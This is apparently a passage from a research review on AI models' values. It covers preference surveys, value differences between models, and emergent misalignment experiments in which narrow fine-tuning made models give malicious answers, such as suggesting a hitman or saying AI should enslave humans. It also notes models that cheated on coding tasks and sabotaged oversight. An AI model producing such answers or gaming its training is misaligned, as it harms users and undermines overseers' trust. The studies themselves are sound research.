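| Prompt urging the model to do its best, against the same prompt without this | 77% |
| Telling the model it is "world-class", against telling it it is "skilled" | 61% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 41% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second rules out one simple explanation, that the models were already writing as well as they could. Promising a preferred outcome produced no better work than promising nothing.

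The rankings could still be meaningful despite this experiment. Many of the outcomes were good, and someone who would rescue her compatriots first may work just as hard to rescue foreigners. But if saving lives mattered to these models as it does to most people, we would expect them to work better when lives were at stake than when nothing was. The harmful outcomes did affect the work, but Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have responded to a familiar cue without weighing the result.

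A model's preferences may influence its behavior more when it has a choice to make. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and others, who found that models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues therefore had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked.

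In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Most picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative tasks of the same length, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to choose questions that involved explaining concepts and to avoid ones that involved making ethical judgements or recommending products. When two questions differed only in that the honest answer to one would be unwelcome to the person asking, the models chose that one about one time in seven, rather than half the time.

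Wang and colleagues also let the models write whatever they liked, then made up questions that would call for that kind of writing. Nearly every model preferred the made-up questions to ones people had actually asked. The researchers argue that such preferences are emergent, meaning developers' training objectives don't easily explain them, since companies want their products to do dull work and answer customers' questions.

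A model's choice of a task it then has to do is better evidence of its values than its answer to a question about a hypothetical parrot. It is still unclear whether working through a long list of temperatures is a burden to a language model. The text it learned from is full of people complaining about tedious work, so a model playing a human-like character might avoid such work for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues had no access to versions of the models from before post-training, so they could not tell which preferences came from the text. But if a model reliably avoids a kind of task, its users will notice, wherever the preference came from.

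### How far models differ from one another

How alike language models seem depends heavily on the questions they are asked. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that models would answer differently. They generated requests that set two values from a list of 3,307 against each other. For example, a user wants an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson, which pits responsible creativity against moral instruction. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another program scored how strongly each answer favoured either value, from 0 to 6.

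At least two of the models differed significantly in their responses to more than 220,000 of about 300,000 requests, and most of them did on more than 70,000. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. The companies' models differed less clearly on some other values, including social equity and personal growth.

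Models disagree less often in ordinary use than these numbers suggest. The researchers wrote the requests to force a conflict and made many of them harder by giving the user strong opinions. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so it is fairly easy to find one pair that disagrees. Some disagreements also have causes other than a difference in values. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions because Anthropic had added a separate filter against biological weapons. OpenAI's five models often disagreed with one another, although the company had published a single set of rules for all of them. Models from one company can develop differently when its rules leave room for interpretation.

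The models look more uniform on everyday dilemmas. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and advice for men and for women, such as a woman's choice between moving to a city and staying in her small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these values into four broad kinds. Then GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Gemini model each chose an option. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection in every forum.

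In Schwartz and Bardi's surveys, by contrast, people in most countries put benevolence first. The two results don't directly conflict, because those people were rating values in general, not deciding whether someone should leave town. Chen and colleagues worry about *homogenisation*, in which the same few programs push everyone who asks them for advice in the same direction. Such a woman would probably get more varied advice from a thousand friends than from a thousand conversations with one chatbot. If many people followed the chatbot's advice, their choices might become more alike even if their values did not.

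Wang and colleagues found that the median correlation between two models' preferences for types of question was 0.79. For the industries they preferred to work in, correlations were mostly around 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed. Of 400 essays the models wrote on subjects they chose, 84% were contemplative, and memory was the most common theme. But when the models had free time with a computer and web access, their activities varied. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. These were the most capable models in the study, and later models may behave differently.

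Models from the same company can rank outcomes very differently. Chawla and colleagues report that the rankings Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B gave on the Moral Machine dilemmas correlated at only 0.06. Gemma 4 mostly spared children and pregnant women. Its ranking resembled the most common human one, which best described 59% of the choices in the human data. Another 26% fitted a ranking that protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 showed none of this disagreement found among people.

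### What similarity would mean

If capable models do have similar values, the most obvious explanation is their shared training on human text, which larger models predict better. Trhlik and colleagues think pretraining explains their results too, because the effects of setting appeared in models from the United States, France and China.

Post-training could also make models alike, since most developers reward similar conduct in an assistant. Wang and colleagues cite Jiang and others, who argue that current methods of training on human feedback penalise diversity and reward answers that most people accept. To separate this effect from that of the training text, researchers would have to give the same choices to models before and after post-training. If the models already made similar choices before post-training, the text would be the more likely cause.

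Developers can also train a new model on an older model's answers, including those of a competitor's model. Similarity between the two models' values would then be weak evidence of a general pattern. Unusual shared preferences would be a useful clue that this had happened. Any two models may agree that peace is better than war, but if both rank the same obscure museum above the same obscure library, one may have learned from the other.

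The last possibility is a real *attractor*, a set of values towards which capable minds move wherever they start. An attractor would make larger models agree more, but so would better learning of the same text or a fall in random error. These models learned from much the same text and so started close together, which makes their agreement weak evidence for an attractor. Better evidence would come from systems that had learned from very different material and still ended up with the same values. If those values were also unlike the ones in human writing, shared text could not explain the agreement.

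### A few related systems

Twenty language models are a much smaller sample of minds than they appear to be. Suppose that half of what determines a model's preferences comes from an origin that all 20 share, and that the rest varies independently. The standard formula for the effective number of related observations, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), gives 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, so the 20 models would provide less evidence about minds with other origins than two unrelated models would. If the shared part were 79%, the effective number would be about 1.25. Adding another thousand chatbots would barely raise either number.

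The models are also a selected group. Companies release those that customers will pay for, and discard versions that insult people or ignore instructions. A survey of released models can therefore miss values that training sometimes produces but no company would sell. It covers only the reachable minds that current methods produce and companies can sell. It can't show how much of mind-design space has similar values, which would require more varied minds and a way to measure the size of regions in that space.

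Like Schwartz's questionnaires, these surveys cover human concerns, and a model has to choose one of the two outcomes even if neither matters to it. A system trained only on pure mathematics, the kind Gyges mentioned, would be far more informative than another chatbot. But it wouldn't understand the outcomes in these surveys, so researchers would need another way to find out what it cares about.

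## What happens to an AI model's values when its training or persona is changed

Surveys of released models record only the values that their training happened to produce. Researchers can also copy a model, train the copy on something new, and ask both versions the same questions. They can't do this with people, so when they study a patient with a brain injury, they have no uninjured copy to compare him with.

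### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA* reports that the original model hardly ever wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time. On subjects unrelated to programming, about 20% of the retrained model's answers were harmful, compared with none of the original's. Its answers included a suggestion that a woman fed up with her husband could hire a hitman and a claim that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

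The share of harmful answers rose to 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos y esclavizar*. An outside expert quoted there said small models barely changed. Betley attributes this to more powerful models being better at generalising, which means they also generalise malice.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on insecure code and, separately, on a matching set of secure code. They included the secure code because any extra training might disturb a model. They asked every version eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behavior.

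| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code didn't lower the scores of OpenAI's two models, but it lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points. About a third of Qwen3's drop after training on insecure code might therefore have happened with harmless code too.

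*Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, describes models trained on harmless statements of taste. Of their coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on insecure code. A rate of around 5% is therefore weak evidence that malicious examples caused the misalignment, though the rates in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are far higher.

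### How far the effect spreads and how easily it reverses

Training on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used GPT-4o to write good and bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, then trained copies of the model on each kind. Bad advice on any of the eight subjects produced broad misalignment, while good advice did not. A model trained on bad advice about cars told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

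Training a model on bad advice appears to do more than remove the safety training that companies give their models. It affected a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests about as much as the ordinary one. Before this training, that version gave bad answers in a few narrow areas, such as conversations with suicidal users, and it became broadly malicious only afterward.

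OpenAI researchers also tried *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. When they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, it too became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the model probably already had most of what it needed to behave maliciously.

Less artificial training had weaker effects. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Training on text written by people, rather than on synthetic advice, caused broad misalignment only if it made the model slightly incoherent or the model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary training isn't always safe, though. Costa and Vicente cite later work in which cheating during a company's own reinforcement learning led to emergent misalignment.

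The change is also easy to reverse. After Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, training it on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

### When post-training sets a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout ordinary post-training to find out when it shapes what a model says about contested questions. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. They call the averaged results "values", but these are closer to opinion poll answers. A model could change its position on immigration without changing what it values most.

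The opinions came mostly from *supervised fine-tuning*, the first stage of post-training, in which a model trains on sample conversations. One set of samples, WildChat, came from real conversations with an older chatbot that tended to avoid taking sides, and 72% of the relevant answers in it were neutral. Training on WildChat raised the probability that a small Llama model would give a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Another set, Alpaca, consisted of synthetic instructions with mostly supportive answers, and training on it made the same Llama model more supportive of immigration. Developers chose both sets to teach models to follow instructions, so the opinions were a side effect.

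The next stage is *preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to write more like the better one. Most of the shifts in values that Bhatia and colleagues report from this stage are around 0.1, but one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, which is not far below the largest effects of the first stage. Their conclusion that preference optimisation with standard data causes little or no change in values is therefore somewhat overstated.

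They explain the generally small changes by the data. The better and worse answers in standard sets usually take the same side and differ in length or tone, so a model can't learn an opinion from the comparison. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The outcome then depended on the method:

- *PPO* includes the usual penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, and it left opinions on immigration almost unchanged. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.
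- *DPO* raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers were supportive. It moved the model only part of the way when they were opposed, because the model had rarely given such answers before.
- *SimPO* stops pushing once the model favours the better answer by a set margin, and it raised support by 0.15.

These results are compatible with emergent misalignment. Betley et al. used supervised fine-tuning, the stage that moved opinions most, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that differed sharply from the unrewarded ones. Later training can change a model a great deal, but standard preference data provides little signal for such a change.

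### Characters in the network

The *persona selection model*, proposed by Sam Marks and others at Anthropic, would explain why a model trained to give bad advice about cars might also suggest robbing a bank. On this account, a network learns to imitate many characters, and post-training selects the helpful assistant from among them. A competent assistant would hardly ever sabotage a user's code, but a malicious or sarcastic character might. Training a model on sabotage therefore moves it towards such characters, who also behave badly in other ways, such as saying cruel things about someone's husband.

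Wang and colleagues found support for this inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks a network's activity down into features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Of its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models and tested whether turning each one up or down changed the model's answers. The feature with the strongest effect is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made misaligned copies behave better. The misaligned reasoning models sometimes named the part they were playing, such as a "bad boy persona".

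In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such features. In four models with public weights, turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This shows what the features respond to, but showing that the stories created them would require training a model without those stories.

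Other findings suggest that narrow training does more than change a model's character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the training damages answers to some questions more than others, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the training partly predicts how well it will answer afterwards. Costa and Vicente cite related work by Li and others, in which rates of harm varied with how close the questions were to the training examples. Telling a model to play an evil character did not produce the same pattern, which is some evidence against the idea that the training flips a single switch to evil.

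Costa and Vicente argue that the training also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They had each version answer every question in a moral questionnaire ten times as each of 100 different people. Before training, 19% of GPT-4o's ratings were the lowest or highest possible. That rose to 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Across the four models, the differences between the characters' average answers grew by 70% after insecure code, but each character also became much less consistent from one attempt to the next. The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so the inconsistency wasn't simply due to a broad loss of ability. However, secure code also caused much of it. A wider spread of answers can therefore mean that a model is portraying people more crudely, rather than expressing a wider range of values.

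### What changes with the persona and what carries over

A developer can also change a model's character without any training, by describing a new one in the prompt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects preferences inside the network. They had two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B, choose between two tasks at a time, and calculated a utility for each task from the choices, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes.

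They then tried to read these utilities from the network's activity. When a model reaches the end of a task's description, its state at any one layer is a long list of numbers, *x*. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

Gilg and colleagues chose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit 4,000 tasks, and tested the probe on other tasks. Its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. They remained accurate when the researchers fitted the probe without any tasks from a subject, such as mathematics, and then tested it on that subject.

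Gilg and colleagues next gave Gemma six personas besides its usual assistant, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and a sadist named Damien Kross who enjoys suffering for its own sake. Correlations between the preferences of any two of the seven personas ranged from −0.27 to 0.51. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had found a median correlation of 0.79 between separate models, using a different set of choices. A paragraph of instructions may therefore make preferences differ more than training by rival companies does, although Gilg and colleagues deliberately picked personas that differed.

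When Gemma had the assistant persona, the probe scored harmless answers well above harmful ones, but with the sadist persona, harmful answers scored slightly higher. A similar probe, applied to a separate program's processing of the same conversations, still scored the harmless answers higher, so the wording alone doesn't easily explain the reversal. In Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

The way the network represents preferences partly carried over between personas. The sadist's preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have had a slight negative correlation with the sadist's preferences. Instead, the assistant probe's predictions correlated with them at +0.24. That correlation is weak, but in all 42 combinations of one persona's probe and another persona's preferences, the probe did better than the similarity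 between the two personas would predict.

Gilg and colleagues also used the assistant's probe to control choices. They added its weights to Gemma's activity while the model read one task and subtracted them while it read the other. Across the six new personas, this moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%. Even the sadist would pick a helpful task when steered this way. The personas seem to share part of an internal scale for how attractive a task is, but they place different tasks at the top.

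Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that a model's different personas share an underlying set of preferences. Each probe leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. If one hidden agent with its own preferences were behind every persona, as some people suspect, the probes might all have leaned towards the same preferences.

This is less certain when training, rather than a prompt, creates the character. The researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, and the assistant's probe then predicted almost nothing about its preferences (a correlation of −0.10). But in a small Llama model, a probe transferred to eleven characters that other researchers had created by training, including a malicious one. Steering had also failed in Qwen, so the difference may be due to the model rather than how the character was created.

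### Shallow values or a choice of characters

One reading of these results is that language models have shallow values, which a small change can replace with almost anything. Training on a few thousand lines of bad code turns a polite assistant into an advocate of murder, and training on a couple of hundred good examples turns it back. The values of the Dutch adults who answered the same questionnaire over 12 years were far more stable.

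The other possibility is that a model holds many human-like characters and training only selects among them. A small amount of training could then change its behaviour completely without creating any new values. Suppose a model starts out treating a malicious author as a million times less likely than a helpful one, and that the malicious author is twice as likely as the helpful one to write each piece of sabotaged code. After 20 examples, the model would treat the two as about equally likely, since 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million.

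Training changes a network only while its answers still differ from the examples, so most of the 6,000 bad examples may have added very little. That could explain how 200 good examples reversed the effect of the bad ones, which would be impossible if every example counted equally. The quick reversal is therefore consistent with both interpretations.

If values are shallow, enough of the right training could move them anywhere in mind-design space. If training selects among characters, models' values stay within the range that human writing describes. This is only partly reassuring, because people have written about sadists, vengeful gods and machines that turn everything into paperclips. Still, some minds would be much easier to reach than others.

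The malicious answers favour selection, since there is no obvious reason why training on code would otherwise produce a whole villainous character. But the experimenters were looking for malice when they asked models what they would do as ruler of the world and scored the answers. If the training had also given a model a strange new preference that no human character has, these tests would probably have missed it.

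A better test would be to try to teach a model such a taste, for example by training it to recommend whichever restaurant comes first in the alphabet, even when the user would clearly prefer another. Researchers could then ask it to choose between holidays, charities and people to rescue. If it chose alphabetically in all of these cases, even when that meant sacrificing things it used to care about, and learned to do so from as few examples as it takes to make a model act like a villain, its values would be shallow and human writing would not limit them. If it kept the habit only for restaurants, or turned into a familiar kind of unhelpful or obsessive person, that would support the view that training selects among characters the model already knows.

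Another test would vary the training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes language models trained only on writing from before 1931, and models of the same design trained on the modern web. Researchers could train both kinds further on the same bad advice about, say, cooking and money. If training selects characters from text, the older models should act like the swindlers and tyrants in books of their period, and the modern ones should talk more about AI taking over. If both kinds changed in the same way, the characters in the training text would explain less than the persona selection model implies.
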